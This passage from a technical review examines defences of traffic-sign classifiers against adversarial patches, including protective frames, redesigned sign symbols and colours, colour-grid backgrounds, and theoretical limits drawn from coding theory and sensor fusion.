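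A more serious problem is that Wang, Yin and colleagues define a defensive patch as one that restores the right label when added to an image that has already been disturbed, so the defender acts last. On a street, the frame would be in place for years, and an attacker could photograph it and optimise a patch against the framed sign. They don't report testing any patch made that way. They did find that, across 500 images, changing a ResNet's answer took more optimisation steps on average with the frames than without, but the extra steps would only slow down an attacker who has plenty of time.

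Unlike fog, an attacker can respond to the pattern. He could cover part of it, make a patch that cancels its effect, or copy it. A sticker that makes a network more certain of "warplane" is very similar to Brown and colleagues' "toaster" sticker. The main difference in how they are made is that the warplane sticker is trained only on pictures of warplanes. Pestana and colleagues saw this danger and also trained their flat stickers only on the target class, to limit any effect on other objects. This is weak protection, because the loss doesn't penalise a motorbike sticker for making the network label a bus as a motorbike. A defender would have to add pictures of buses to the training and penalise the sticker whenever it changed their label.

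Patterns can also be combined with changes to the model. When Wang, Yin and colleagues added their frames to images for networks trained on adversarial noise, accuracy was 29 points higher on corrupted images and 23 points higher under adversarial attacks than with the training alone. Patterns might work less well with a filter. PAD, for instance, removes regions whose content doesn't match their surroundings, which would probably include an optimised sticker on a landing pad.

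## Redesigning traffic signs to resist patches

Traffic signs can be redesigned, not just fitted with a sticker or frame, because a single standard specifies how every sign of a class must look. Shua and colleagues change the symbol on each sign and its colour while training a classifier to resist attacks on the new signs. Jinghan Yang's *RED*, which doesn't simulate any attacks, fills each sign's background with a grid of colours that identifies its class.

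### Adding the sign standard to adversarial training

Shua and colleagues start from the objective of adversarial training and let the defender adjust the sign standard S as well as the weights θ:

minimise E[ max L(f_θ(x′), y) ] over θ and S, where the maximum runs over δ and the permitted masks M

The specification S gives each class of sign a symbol and a colour. The image x shows a sign of class y made to S, and x′ is the same image with the attacker's patch on it.

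The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses a patch after seeing both the new sign and the new model, as a real attacker would on a street. Wang, Yin and colleagues did not expose their frames to such an attacker.

The user supplies three things: a sign standard that lists which features may change and by how much, an adversarial training method, and a program that makes realistic pictures of signs from any version of the standard. The program is necessary because the redesigned signs don't exist yet and can't be photographed. The experiments allowed changes only to the symbol and its colour. Signs kept their shape and red border, so a triangle still meant a warning and a circle still meant a prohibition.

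### Choosing the symbols and colours

Shua and colleagues chose the symbols first. For each of seven signs, they found five alternative symbols by searching the internet for terms such as "bike silhouette". They trained five models on each alternative because adversarial training gave inconsistent results between runs. They then kept the symbol with the highest average robust accuracy on validation images.

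This is a greedy search, which picks a good symbol for each sign without trying every combination. Five alternatives for each of seven signs give 78,125 combinations, too many to train a model on each. The greedy search is still slow because it trains five models for each of the 35 alternatives, or 175 in total. Training one model took about eight hours on a single graphics processor, so the whole search would take about two months on one.

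A colour is three numbers between 0 and 1, for red, green and blue, so the program can improve it by gradient. Each round goes like this:

1. The program adversarially trains the classifier on a quarter of the training images, with the symbols in their current colours.
2. It attacks the images and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each symbol's colour c.
3. It moves the colour a small distance α in the direction that lowers the loss:

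c ← clip(c − α·sign(∇L), 0, 1)

With α at 0.01, a colour value needs at least 100 rounds to cross its range. The program runs 400 rounds, or 100 passes through the training images. All signs of a class share one colour, so the gradient must pass back from each finished picture through the simulated blur, noise and darkness to the colour in the standard. The existing image program could not supply these gradients, so the team rewrote 15 of its effects to provide them.

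The colour stage took 23 hours on one processor. To check whether others would have to repeat it, the team trained new models from scratch on the finished standard. With all seven signs redesigned, the new models' robust accuracy was within 1.66 percentage points of that of the model trained while the colours were changing. An authority could therefore publish a standard and leave each car manufacturer to train its own classifier on it.

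### Robust accuracy on the new signs

The seven classes are "no overtaking", "no overtaking by trucks", "no trucks", "slippery road", "road works", "children" and "cyclists crossing". Shua and colleagues started with 14 street scenes, half with a round sign and half with a triangular one, and mirrored them to make 28. They put each symbol into every scene with the right shape of sign, which gave 98 pictures, and made 225 random variations of each, for a total of 22,050. The test pictures came from four scenes that the team kept out of training.

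To find the hardest test, the team compared several attacks on a classifier trained with Defence against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), which trains on images with one optimised rectangle. The strongest was a new version of Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack. It places four squares, covering about 5% of the image in total, where a plain square raises the loss most. It then optimises their content in any colours, whereas the original stickers were only black and white. This attack beat a single rectangle placed in the same way, Brown and colleagues' universal sticker, and versions with fewer squares.

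The table compares classifiers trained with DOA on the original signs and on the redesigned ones, under the four-square attack. It also includes a separate experiment with faint noise, which could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the full range. For that experiment, the team produced a different set of signs and used a different training method.

| Attack and network | No attack, original signs | No attack, new signs | Attacked, original signs | Attacked, new signs |
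|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, ResNet | 95.81% | 97.11% | 67.53% | 83.86% |
| Patches, MobileNet | 92.50% | 95.58% | 45.28% | 69.86% |
| Noise, ResNet | 87.84% | 93.47% | 49.25% | 74.43% |
| Noise, MobileNet | 77.29% | 89.33% | 28.09% | 60.58% |
| Noise, VGG | 87.98% | 93.34% | 48.55% | 73.88% |

Redesigning the signs halved the ResNet's error rate under patch attack, from about 32% to 16%. MobileNet, a network designed to run on small devices, did slightly better on the new signs than the ResNet did on the old ones. VGG has no patch result because its adversarial training on the original signs failed.

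Accuracy without an attack rose in every row. Defences often lower this accuracy, as DOA did on US signs in Wu and colleagues' tests, but a redesign can make the signs easier to tell apart whether or not anyone attacks them. This is an advantage over changing only the model, because the defender doesn't have to accept more errors on unattacked signs to gain robustness.

The gains are probably somewhat smaller than the table shows. Shua and colleagues ran the colour optimisation ten times and reported the run with the highest robust accuracy on validation images, not test images. Even so, choosing the best of ten favours the method when results vary between runs. But the gains appear in both networks tested with patches and all three tested with noise. Redesigning the signs also raised robust accuracy from 52.67% to 69.26% under a second training method for noise.

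For the noise experiment, the team also used a verification program to try to prove that no successful attack existed on the images that had survived. The program neither proved this nor found a successful attack.

### Why colour helped more than the symbol

Optimising the colours helped more than choosing new symbols, probably because colour covers the whole symbol, while the shapes of two symbols may differ in only a few places. For instance, "no overtaking" and "no overtaking by trucks" differ in one of the two vehicles. An attacker can put stickers on that vehicle, but stickers limited to 5% of the image can't hide all of the symbol's colour.

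The optimised colours ended up close to black, red, green, blue, yellow, magenta and cyan, which are all the extremes of the colour range except white. To test whether an authority could skip the optimisation and just give each sign a different strong colour, the team assigned these seven extremes to the seven signs at random. This gave a worse result than choosing better symbols and leaving the colours as they were, and so did using random colours from the whole range.

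It's not obvious why the optimised colours did so much better than the same extremes in a random order. It may matter which sign gets which colour. For example, two warning signs with similar symbols need very different colours, while a warning sign and a prohibition sign already differ in shape. The classifier and the colours adapting to each other during training can't explain the gap, since classifiers trained from scratch did nearly as well.

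Having seven strong colours for only seven signs also favours the method. GTSRB has 43 classes, and a full standard would have to use colours that are closer together or give several signs the same one. Shape and symbol could still separate many of them, but the benefit per sign might well shrink. Shua and colleagues say the method isn't ready for real roads and needs testing on more classes.

### Pictures of signs that nobody has made

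All of these results come from synthetic pictures and patches. To see how realistic the pictures were, Shua and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic pictures of the original signs and tested them on real GTSRB photographs of the same seven classes. The DOA-trained classifier got 95.81% of the synthetic pictures right and 93.38% of the real ones. An ordinary classifier fell from 93.31% to 79.49%, while one trained on real photographs reached 97.18%.

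The result for DOA is reassuring because the patch experiments used this training method. But it applies to the old designs, since there are no photographs of the new ones. The new signs rely more on colour, which printing, sunlight and cameras change. Anyone changing a standard would first want to photograph printed copies of the new signs at night and after some years outdoors.

The team argues that real patches would be less effective than digital ones because printing a patch and capturing it with a camera degrade it. They therefore call their robust accuracy a lower bound on accuracy under a physical attack. That is reasonable for the patch, but the sign must also be printed and captured by the camera. If its colours come out wrong, the classifier could do worse than in the digital test.

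### Whether people can read them

A redesigned sign is of little use if drivers struggle to read it, so Shua and colleagues tested their designs on people in an online study. Each participant saw one of three sets of signs: the originals, those optimised against patches, or those optimised against noise. Participants first saw a legend explaining the seven signs, then classified 14 pictures, two of each sign, by choosing from seven answers. The scenes and visual effects were the same for all three groups.

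Of the 118 people who finished, the team excluded ten with unusually low scores. The other 108 had held a driving licence for a median of six years. On average they classified 94% of the original signs correctly, 93% of those optimised against patches and 90% of those optimised against noise. The drop from the original signs was not statistically significant for the signs optimised against patches (p = 0.11), but it was for those optimised against noise (p < 0.01).

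The signs that resist patches are still about as easy to recognise as the old ones, at least for someone at a screen who has just read the legend. Drivers have less time, and many would be used to the old signs. The study also doesn't show whether colour-blind drivers could read the new signs. They could still use the symbol, so the colours might just not help them, but a coloured symbol can also have less contrast than a black one. Shua and colleagues suggest adding a constraint for colour blindness to the optimisation.

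### RED: a colour grid behind the sign

*RED* (Robust Environmental Design) adds identifying information to the area around the symbol, rather than to the symbol itself as the seven-sign experiment did. A stop sign keeps its outline and the word "STOP", but a grid of coloured squares replaces the red behind the word. Every stop sign has the same grid, and each other class of sign has its own. If a patch covers part of the sign, the remaining squares should be enough to identify the sign.

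The classifier takes a vote over small visible parts of the image, as in Levine and Feizi's derandomised smoothing. On an ordinary sign, such a part may show only plain red or white, which many classes share. Yang proposes changing the sign so that its small parts are easier to classify.

The program designs the grids and trains the classifier together. Let α be the grid for an image's class and gⱼ the operation that hides everything except part j. The program aims to

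minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ L(f(gⱼ(xᵢ with grid α)), yᵢ) over the grids and the weights of f

where i runs over the training images and j over the visible parts. In practice:

1. The program starts with random colours in every grid.
2. It inserts each class's grid into photographs of that class, behind the lettering or symbol.
3. It hides most of each image and measures the classifier's loss on the parts that remain.
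4. It adjusts the grid colours and the classifier's weights to lower the total loss, then returns to step 2.

The procedure tests designs on many views with most of the sign missing, and favors those that the classifier can still recognize in all of them. These views replace the search for the most harmful patch, so the procedure simulates no patches and avoids the computation that search would require at each step.

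The photographs in step 2 come from LISA and GTSRB, so the program has to make a flat grid look as though it was already on the sign in the picture. It tilts and stretches the grid using the sign's position in the photograph. To learn how colours change between the printer and the camera, Yang printed 22 samples and photographed them at different times of day, in different light and from different distances.

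### How fine the grid should be

Yang compared plain signs with grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 10 by 10 squares, while varying how much of the image was visible to the classifier. The table gives the classifier's accuracy.

| Visible share | LISA, plain | LISA, 3 × 3 | LISA, 5 × 5 | LISA, 10 × 10 | GTSRB, plain | GTSRB, 3 × 3 | GTSRB, 5 × 5 | GTSRB, 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 50% | 96% | 94% | 90% | 48% | 61% | 55% | 50% |
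| 20% | 65% | 99% | 99% | 92% | 71% | 98% | 99% | 88% |
| 26% | 78% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 84% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 40% | 91% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 95% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The clearest evidence for the idea behind RED comes from a test that involved no attacks, so the result doesn't depend on how good the attacks were. When only 13% of the image was visible, the 3 by 3 grid nearly doubled accuracy on US signs.

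On German signs, the grids helped much less with a 13% view, but they caught up at 20% and 26%. GTSRB has 43 classes and Yang's version of LISA has 16, so the German grids must distinguish more classes with the same few squares. Each square in a 3 by 3 grid takes up 11% of the grid's area, so a 13% view shows little more than one square's worth of colour.

Finer grids did no better here, and the 10 by 10 grid did worst at the two smallest sizes, even though a finer grid fits more squares into the same view and could in principle carry more information. Small squares may blur together in low-resolution photographs, or it may be harder for the program to choose good colours for 100 squares than for nine.

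### Results under attack

Yang tested the signs against Eykholt and colleagues' stickers and against patches covering up to 30% of the image. The table compares results on digital images for plain signs without a defence, plain signs with the vote, and redesigned signs with the vote.

| Signs and method | No attack | Stickers | 10% patch | 30% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, plain, no defence | 99% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
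| LISA, plain, vote | 82% | 88% | 75% | 63% |
| LISA, redesigned, vote | 99% | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| GTSRB, plain, no defence | 99% | 20% | 15% | 2% |
| GTSRB, plain, vote | 84% or 96% | 75% | 91% | 87% |
| GTSRB, redesigned, vote | 99% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

Taken at face value, these results are excellent. The vote alone lowers accuracy on unattacked US signs by 17 points, and the redesign recovers all of it. The redesigned signs also did well against triangular patches and against several small patches at once. Yang included the multiple patches because they can spoil more of the visible parts than one patch of the same total area. With several patches covering 30% of the image, the classifier got 93% of the redesigned signs right in both datasets, compared with 59% of plain US signs and 85% of plain German ones.

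However, *RED* is a short workshop paper by a single author, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. One table gives the vote's accuracy on unattacked German signs as 84% and another gives 96%, though both list the same results under attack. The two tables may use views of different sizes. In the grid experiment, accuracy on plain German signs was 84% with 26% of the image visible and 95% with 40%. But if 84% is correct, the classifier did better with a patch covering 10% of the image than with no patch, which makes little sense.

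The US results have the same problem, with 88% correct under the sticker attack and 82% without it. Some larger patches also did less damage than smaller ones. When Yang used several patches on plain German signs, the vote was 71% accurate with a quarter of the image covered and 85% accurate with 30% covered. An attacker with more space can always do at least as well as one with less, so some of these attacks were weaker than they could have been.

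The vote also means that a patch has to spoil many small views at once, and one made to fool a classifier that sees the whole sign may be bad at this. Yang does not say which kind of classifier the patches were designed against. Yang also defines the attack with a bound ε on the values inside the patch, but does not say how large ε is.

A rough calculation suggests that a well-adapted attack could overturn even a unanimous vote. Suppose the visible parts are vertical strips, as in Levine and Feizi's main method, and each shows 26% of the image. A square patch covering 10% of the image is 32% as wide as the image, so it overlaps about 26% + 32% = 58% of the strips. If the attacker could change the answer on all of those, he would control a majority of the votes.

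Narrower strips that show 13% of the image would reduce this to about 45%, and a nearly unanimous vote would then be safe. But a square patch covering 30% of the image is 55% as wide as the image and touches more than half of the strips however narrow they are, so no vote among strips can be proven safe against it. Yang reports no certified accuracy at any patch size, so the 95% and 99% for 30% patches measure only how the signs did against the attacks in the paper.

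On plain German signs, the vote got 87% right under a 30% patch. The classifier must therefore have given the right answer in many of the strips that such a patch touches, using only part of an ordinary sign. It could be that robust, but given the other oddities, weak attacks seem at least as likely an explanation. Weak attacks would also make the redesigned signs look more robust than they are.

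The table also lacks a useful comparison with the redesigned signs without the vote. A classifier that takes the whole sign as input might do nearly as well with the grids, and it would run only once per image. It might also do much worse if it learned to rely on one or two squares that a patch could cover.

### The photographs of printed signs

Yang printed eight of the redesigned signs on 16-by-18-inch boards. The US signs were a stop sign, an arrow and two speed limits, and the German signs were a stop sign, a truck warning and two speed limits. Yang photographed each sign about 50 times, for roughly 400 photographs in total, in different places and weather and at different times of day, with the camera handheld or on a stick.

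A printed grid can still work when the weather changes and the sign is photographed with a real camera. The classifier correctly classified 97% to 99% of these photographs when attacks covered 10% of the image, and 93% to 99% when they covered 30%. These results are almost the same as the digital ones, which suggests that the simulated colours and angles were realistic.

The trial is weaker evidence about physical attacks. The paper describes printing the signs but never mentions printing a patch or sticking one to a sign. Yang most likely added the patches to the photographs afterwards, which would make the attack digital. The figures for current signs in the same table also appear to come from the datasets, not from printing and photographing those signs in the same way, so differences between the photographs may explain part of the gap.

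The trial didn't test how well people could read the signs. RED keeps the words, digits and outline of a sign, but a bright checkerboard behind black digits could make them harder to read at a distance. Replacing the red of a stop sign also removes a cue that drivers use before they can make out the word. The signs in the study by Shua and colleagues kept their usual backgrounds, so its results can't show whether RED makes signs harder for people to recognize.

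### Designing for known attacks or for any patch

Yang calls a defence attack-aware if the defender builds it around particular attacks, and attack-agnostic otherwise. Adversarial training is attack-aware, and so is Shua and colleagues' method of choosing colours, which depends on patches generated during training. RED's main version assumes only that the attack is a patch.

When someone invents a better attack, a manufacturer can retrain its classifier and send the new version to its cars, but a road sign stays in place for years. An authority that had optimised its signs against one kind of patch could not quickly replace them. *Reliable Smart Road Signs* (2019), which also considered attackers who physically modify signs, noted that small changes to an attack had defeated defences built for particular classes of attack.

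However, RED's main training procedure includes nothing like a hostile patch, which can supply false information rather than just hide part of the sign. An attacker could copy the colours from a speed-limit grid onto a small sticker and place it on a stop sign, so that some views show squares from both signs. The classifier is never trained to resolve such a conflict. An attack-aware design would have included this conflict in training if its search for patches had found it.

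Shua and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring about the attack-aware approach, because the new signs improved their classifier's accuracy against four separate squares even though it had trained on single rectangles. Another kind of patch could still expose weaknesses that neither attack revealed. The team also has not shown that one design can resist both patches and noise. They optimised a separate set of signs for each and describe combining the two as an open problem.

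Yang also outlines an attack-aware version, AA-RED. It keeps the grids and the partial views, but adds an attacker:

minimise [ max Σᵢ ( L(f(g(xᵢ with grid α)), yᵢ) + L(f(g(xᵢ with grid α and patch δ)), yᵢ) ) ] over the grids and the weights of f, where the maximum runs over permitted patches

The first term rewards correct answers on views of unattacked signs, and the second rewards correct answers on views of attacked ones. At each step, the program finds a damaging patch for the current grids and classifier, then adjusts both. Apart from the partial views and the extra term for clean signs, this is the same kind of problem that Shua and colleagues solve. *RED* gives the algorithm but no results for it, so it's unknown whether adding the attacker would improve the grids.

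That also means nobody can tell from these two papers which approach works better. RED's 95% to 99% can't be compared directly with the 83.86% that Shua and colleagues report, because the signs, networks and attacks all differ. RED's patches were up to six times as large, but Shua and colleagues chose their attack because it was the most damaging of those they tried. A fair comparison would put both designs on the same signs and optimise patches against each complete system, including RED's vote.

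The grids might also be more useful with a different inference rule, such as PatchCleanser. Yang planned to test that combination in an extended version of *RED*, but the public record still shows only the November 2024 version. The combination is promising because Saxena and colleagues found that PatchCleanser fails on speed-limit signs when its masks cover the digits. If the background also identified the speed limit, the classifier could use the part of it left visible around the mask.

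## When no model can recover the right answer

A sign needs a new design only if no model, however well trained, could read the existing one correctly under attack. If some model could, better training might be enough, without replacing any signs. An exact condition separates the two cases.

### Two signs, one attacked picture

Suppose the attacker can place one patch anywhere in the picture. Let a and b be unattacked pictures of two different signs in the same street, from the same angle and in the same light. Suppose the pictures differ only inside two patch-sized regions, R₁ and R₂.

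The attacker covers R₁ on picture a with what b shows there, and R₂ on picture b with what a shows there. The two attacked pictures are then identical, with b's content in R₁, a's content in R₂ and the pixels that a and b share everywhere else. (If the regions overlap, he uses the same colours for the overlap both times.) A classifier that gives this picture one label is wrong about one of the two signs, however much it is trained. A filter couldn't locate the patch either, because the picture is equally consistent with a patch on R₁ and a patch on R₂.

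Conversely, if no two unattacked pictures of different classes differ only inside two patch-sized regions, the right label can always be recovered in principle. Given an attacked picture, a program could search every possible unattacked picture for ones that match it everywhere outside a single patch-sized region. The true original is one match. A match from another class would differ from the original only inside two such regions, which the assumption rules out, so every match has the right label. In practice, nobody could build this program, because nobody could list every possible picture of a stop sign.

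Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, prove a more general result. For each original picture, they consider all the pictures an attacker could make from it. Originals of different classes conflict if the attacker can turn them all into the same picture. The best accuracy any classifier could reach under attack is then the solution to

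maximise Σ pᵢqᵢ, with every qᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ qᵢ ≤ 1 over each group of conflicting originals

where pᵢ is how often original i occurs and qᵢ is the chance of classifying it correctly despite the attack. The theorem works for any kind of attack, but their experiments use noise spread over the whole image. The two-region condition is a deduction from their definition of a conflict, not a result they report.

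### A sign with nine cells

In this invented example, each sign is a 3 by 3 grid of single-coloured cells, and the attacker can repaint one cell. The table shows only the cells where signs A and B differ.

| Cells that differ | Sign A | Sign B | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Blue | Turn A into an exact copy of B |
| 2 | Red, red | Blue, blue | Turn both signs into "red, blue" |
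| 3 | Red, red, red | Blue, blue, blue | Change one cell, leaving a majority of the right colour |

If the two designs differ in two cells, the attacked sign matches neither. A cautious system could report that something is wrong but couldn't identify the sign. If the designs differ in only one cell, the system wouldn't detect anything wrong.

Error-correcting codes, which protect messages sent over unreliable channels, follow the same rule. The minimum distance d of a code is the smallest number of places in which two valid messages differ. A receiver can always correct t errors if d is at least 2t + 1, and can always detect them if d is at least t + 1. If the receiver knows which places are damaged, a distance of t + 1 is also enough to correct them. Knowing where the patch is would therefore make the two-cell signs readable again, but its location can't be learned from the ambiguous picture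 alone.

The limit is slightly more complicated with three signs. If red, blue and green signs differ in only one cell, the attacker can paint that cell yellow on all three, making the signs identical, so a classifier can be right only a third of the time. If they differ in two cells ("red, red", "blue, blue" and "green, green"), any attacked sign still matches at most two of the designs, so guessing randomly between them is right half the time. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same picture could protect only one of the three signs. Dai and colleagues use a similar pair of three-class examples to show that checking classes in pairs can miss part of the problem.

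### From cells to patches

The distance between two pictures is better measured by the smallest number of permitted patches that could cover every difference between them. Counting differing pixels doesn't work for real patches, because a patch covers adjacent pixels. A perfect decoder needs this distance to be at least three for every pair of classes if the attacker may use one patch, and at least 2k + 1 if the attacker may use k patches.

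Speed-limit signs are an obvious worry because, in many typefaces, an 8 is roughly a 3 with both loops closed on the left. One small patch could close the upper loop of the 3 in "30", and another could open the lower loop of the 8 in "80", leaving the same half-closed figure on both signs. Whether a particular patch can do this depends on the typeface and the size of the digits, which Saxena and colleagues don't compare with their patch. If one patch can cover the whole digit, the attacker can print the other digit on it instead.

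A class-coloured grid like the one in *RED* increases the distance because the signs no longer differ only in their digits. If two classes have different colours in all nine squares, repainting any two squares leaves seven that tell them apart. Three colours are enough to give each of the 43 classes in GTSRB a pattern that differs from every other in at least three squares, since a shortened Hamming code provides 729 such patterns. Two colours allow at most 40 such patterns, which is too few.

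These numbers are idealised because they assume the camera reads every uncovered cell correctly. RED's training also lowers only the total loss, so it doesn't guarantee that the two most similar grids differ in three squares. A designer who wanted that guarantee would have to add it as a constraint.

The distance also helps to distinguish a weak sign from a weak method of reading it. No vote among strips can be proven safe against a square patch covering 30% of the picture. But two such patches leave at least 40% of the picture uncovered, so if the grids filled the picture and differed in every square, an attacker with one 30% patch could never make two classes look identical. A better rule for reading the grid could then succeed where the vote has no guarantee.

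### What theory proves about the data

Shua and colleagues justify redesigning signs partly by citing research that treats the data itself as a major influence on robustness. Some of this research calculates a minimum error that applies to every classifier. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, 2019) does this for two classes by pairing pictures of one with pictures of the other. If the classes are equally common, the minimum error is (1 − C)/2, where C is the smallest share of pairs, across all possible pairings, in which the attacker can't make the two pictures identical. If he can make the pictures identical in at most a fifth of the pairs, C is 0.8 and every classifier has an error of at least 10% under attack.

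*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) also derives limits that depend on how the classes are distributed and not on the classifier. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends such limits to losses commonly used to train networks, including cross-entropy. Applying this mathematics to patches means replacing the usual cap on noise with a rule for which pictures one patch can make identical.

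Another group of theorems makes a stronger claim, that for high-dimensional images almost every picture is close to one that the classifier gets wrong. One of them puts the probability that a picture is misclassified, or can be with noise of total size ε, at no less than

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

U is the highest density of pictures anywhere in the class. If the class spreads over much of the space of possible images, U is moderate and the bound approaches 1 as images get larger. If the class occupies a tiny part of the space, U is so large that the bound drops below zero, and the theorem rules nothing out.

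Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked which case applies to real images. They enclosed each class in a box and expressed the box's volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of values describing an image. For pictures of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. At the larger size, n is 27,648, so the box occupies about e^(−80,000) of the space. The measurements relied on altered copies of a few hundred photographs per class, which could make a class look more compact than it is. But the theorem would still be useless at typical noise levels if λ were a thousand times smaller.

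Real classifiers, including adversarially trained ones, still became easier to fool with noise as the resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the network design. Missing information seems an unlikely cause, though the argument for this is not theirs. A model for large pictures could first average them down to a smaller size, which never increases the noise's mean squared value, so it should be about as robust as a model trained on small pictures. The networks apparently didn't learn anything as good as this averaging step.

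Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) study an attack closer to a patch in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*. Their attacker can change a limited number of pixels to any value, but the pixels can be anywhere in the picture. One of their theorems applies to any measure of distance, including the number of patches needed to cover the differences between two pictures. For example, suppose 97% of each class's pictures lie in a typical set, and at most 2% lie within two patches of another class's typical set. Then some classifier has an error of at most 3% + 2% = 5% against one patch. This is the two-region condition with a few exceptions allowed.

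Conversely, another of their theorems shows that if a classifier can withstand changes to many scattered pixels, at least one class must occupy a small part of the space of images. This doesn't automatically hold for patches, because a classifier might withstand changes to one patch but not to the same number of scattered pixels.

Pal and colleagues also built a classifier that resembles the perfect decoder. Each class has a set of "boxes", and each box gives an allowed range for every pixel. The classifier counts the pixels that fall outside each box and returns the label of the box with the fewest. Changing one pixel changes any count by at most one, so the label stays the same as long as the number of changed pixels is less than half the gap between the lowest count and the lowest count for any other class. On small images of handwritten digits, they could certify at least half of the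 test set against changes to 13 pixels, enough to cover any 3 by 3 patch, compared with 12 pixels for the best earlier method. They found such boxes harder to learn on more complicated images, so the method is still far from usable on road signs.

### Absent, unused or blurred

Even when a perfect decoder exists, a trained network may perform far worse. Dai and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with the theoretical limit on three classes of CIFAR10 (planes, birds and ships). At a noise level where the lowest possible error was close to zero, the trained network's error was about 60%, so nearly all of its errors came from the network rather than from missing information in the pictures.

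However, their limit applies to a fixed list of pictures, in this case 1,000 per class. Such a list can lack conflicts that exist in the world, which could make the limit misleading for traffic signs. In GTSRB, a photograph of a 30 sign and one of an 80 sign usually have different backgrounds and lighting, so they differ almost everywhere, and two small patches could hardly ever cover the differences. The calculation would probably find almost no conflicts for patches on this dataset, because a decoder could recognise each photograph by its background. A fairer test would put both signs into the same scene. Shua and colleagues' image program already puts each symbol into several scenes, so someone could measure how much of the difference between two signs two patches can hide, without training a model.

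Three causes of error need to be distinguished. What the attacker leaves visible may lack the information needed for the right answer, the model may fail to use information that is there, or blur and distance may remove that information before it reaches the model.

Training results are the best evidence that a model has left information unused, because training changes the model while the signs stay the same. Rao and colleagues' adversarial training prevented most errors on attacked German signs, so the problem for most of those signs was in the model. The poor result for randomly assigned colours in Shua and colleagues' experiment also seems to reflect unused information. Every class had its own strong colour, which a perfect decoder could have used, but the trained classifier didn't benefit as much.

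It is less clear whether a model could recover the right answer from masked speed-limit signs. After Saxena and colleagues trained their small network on masked signs, masks over the centre no longer caused far more errors than masks elsewhere, so at least some of the missing answers were recoverable from what remained visible. Certification is a harder test because it hides two regions at once. Speed-limit signs make up 651 of the 2,000 test images (about 33%), so the classifier could have reached its certified accuracy of 60.0% without certifying any of them. Saxena and colleagues don't give a separate figure for speed-limit signs after the new training.

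A certificate doesn't prove that the information was visible. Suppose two masks hide everything that distinguishes 30 from 50, and the classifier always answers "50" when it can't see the digits. It could then certify many 50 signs and no 30 signs. Such a default answer could explain some successes within a group of similar signs, but it can't explain most of the gain across 43 classes.

Failure to certify a sign doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the masks are much larger than the patch. With the larger network, the patch was 20 pixels wide and the masks 38, so a mask has about 3.6 times the area. Two masks can therefore hide every difference between two signs even when two patches could not. The 40% of signs without a certificate probably include some where the information is absent, some where the classifier doesn't use it and some where only the oversized masks hide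 it.

It is also unclear why redesigning signs helps. Shua and colleagues' new signs may contain information that survives the attack, or may just be easier for a network to learn. The attack could plausibly remove the information that distinguishes the original "no overtaking" and "no overtaking by trucks" signs, which differ in only one vehicle. By the two-region argument, an attacker with four squares could make these signs identical if eight such squares could cover the differences. Giving the whole symbol a new colour makes this harder because the signs then differ in the other vehicle too.

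Blur and distance affect both old and new designs. A sign with nine well-separated colours may appear as only a few mixed pixels in a photograph taken from far away. Blur also mixes the patch's colours into the pixels around its edge, so the patch affects a slightly larger area than the sticker covers. A model therefore has to tell signs apart by the differences that remain in the camera's pictures. A better lens or a closer view can preserve more of these differences, but it can't add any that aren't on the signs themselves.

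### Maps, more frames and other sensors

Car makers could object that a car doesn't have to identify a sign from one picture. The car films the sign while driving toward it, and may also have a map and other sensors. All of these can add information without anyone repainting the sign.

More frames help with blur, glare and attacks that work only from certain angles, but they don't help if the attacker can make two different signs, such as a 30 and an 80, look the same. The sticker stays on the sign, so every frame shows the same altered object, and a hundred frames are no more informative about which sign it is than one clear frame.

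Other sources of information can help if the sticker doesn't affect them. Research on control systems with falsified sensors gives a precise condition, at least when there is no measurement noise. As *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) explains, a system can recover its exact state despite k falsified sensors if, and only if, the state can still be worked out after removing any 2k of them. This is the two-region argument again, with sensors in place of patches. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) connects it to minimum distance in codes. If there are p sensors and any θ of them are enough to work out the state, the system can tolerate k falsified ones exactly when

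k < (p − θ + 1)/2

By analogy, suppose a car has a camera and a map, either of which is enough to give the speed limit. Then p is 2 and θ is 1, so k must be less than 1. If the camera reads 80 and the map lists 30, one of them is wrong, but the car can't determine which. With a third independent source, such as a radio transmitter on the signpost, it could use the majority value. Adding sources doesn't help if the attacker can falsify half of them, a limit that *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) derives for control systems.

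The formula assumes that any source could be the false one. If we know that the attacker can't change the map, the car can follow the map whenever it disagrees with the camera. But then the camera adds nothing where the map gives the speed limit, and the car will ignore a genuine temporary sign at roadworks. A map is most useful for permanent signs, and the car may have to rely on the camera alone for new or temporary ones.

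A map can also narrow the choice without giving the answer. Dai and colleagues study a version of the problem in which the classifier receives a short list of labels that includes the right one. If an attacker can make three signs look identical, a list of two raises the best possible accuracy from a third to a half. The list solves the problem only if it excludes every sign that the attacker could make look like the true one. Knowing that the road is in a town might rule out a limit of 120 but leave both 30 and 50 possible.

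Another sensor could help even if it couldn't read the sign. If an infrared camera showed the outline of a sticker, the car could ignore that part of the picture. In the nine-cell example, the signs would then need to differ in only two cells instead of three. If they differed in only one cell and the sticker covered it, the car could detect that the sign was unreadable, but not identify it.

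## What each defence promises against an unknown attacker

A defender has to choose a defence before anyone attacks, without knowing what the patch will look like, whether the attacker will know how the defence works, or whether the attack will fit the threat model. A defence can cope with one of these unknowns and fail on another.

### The four claims

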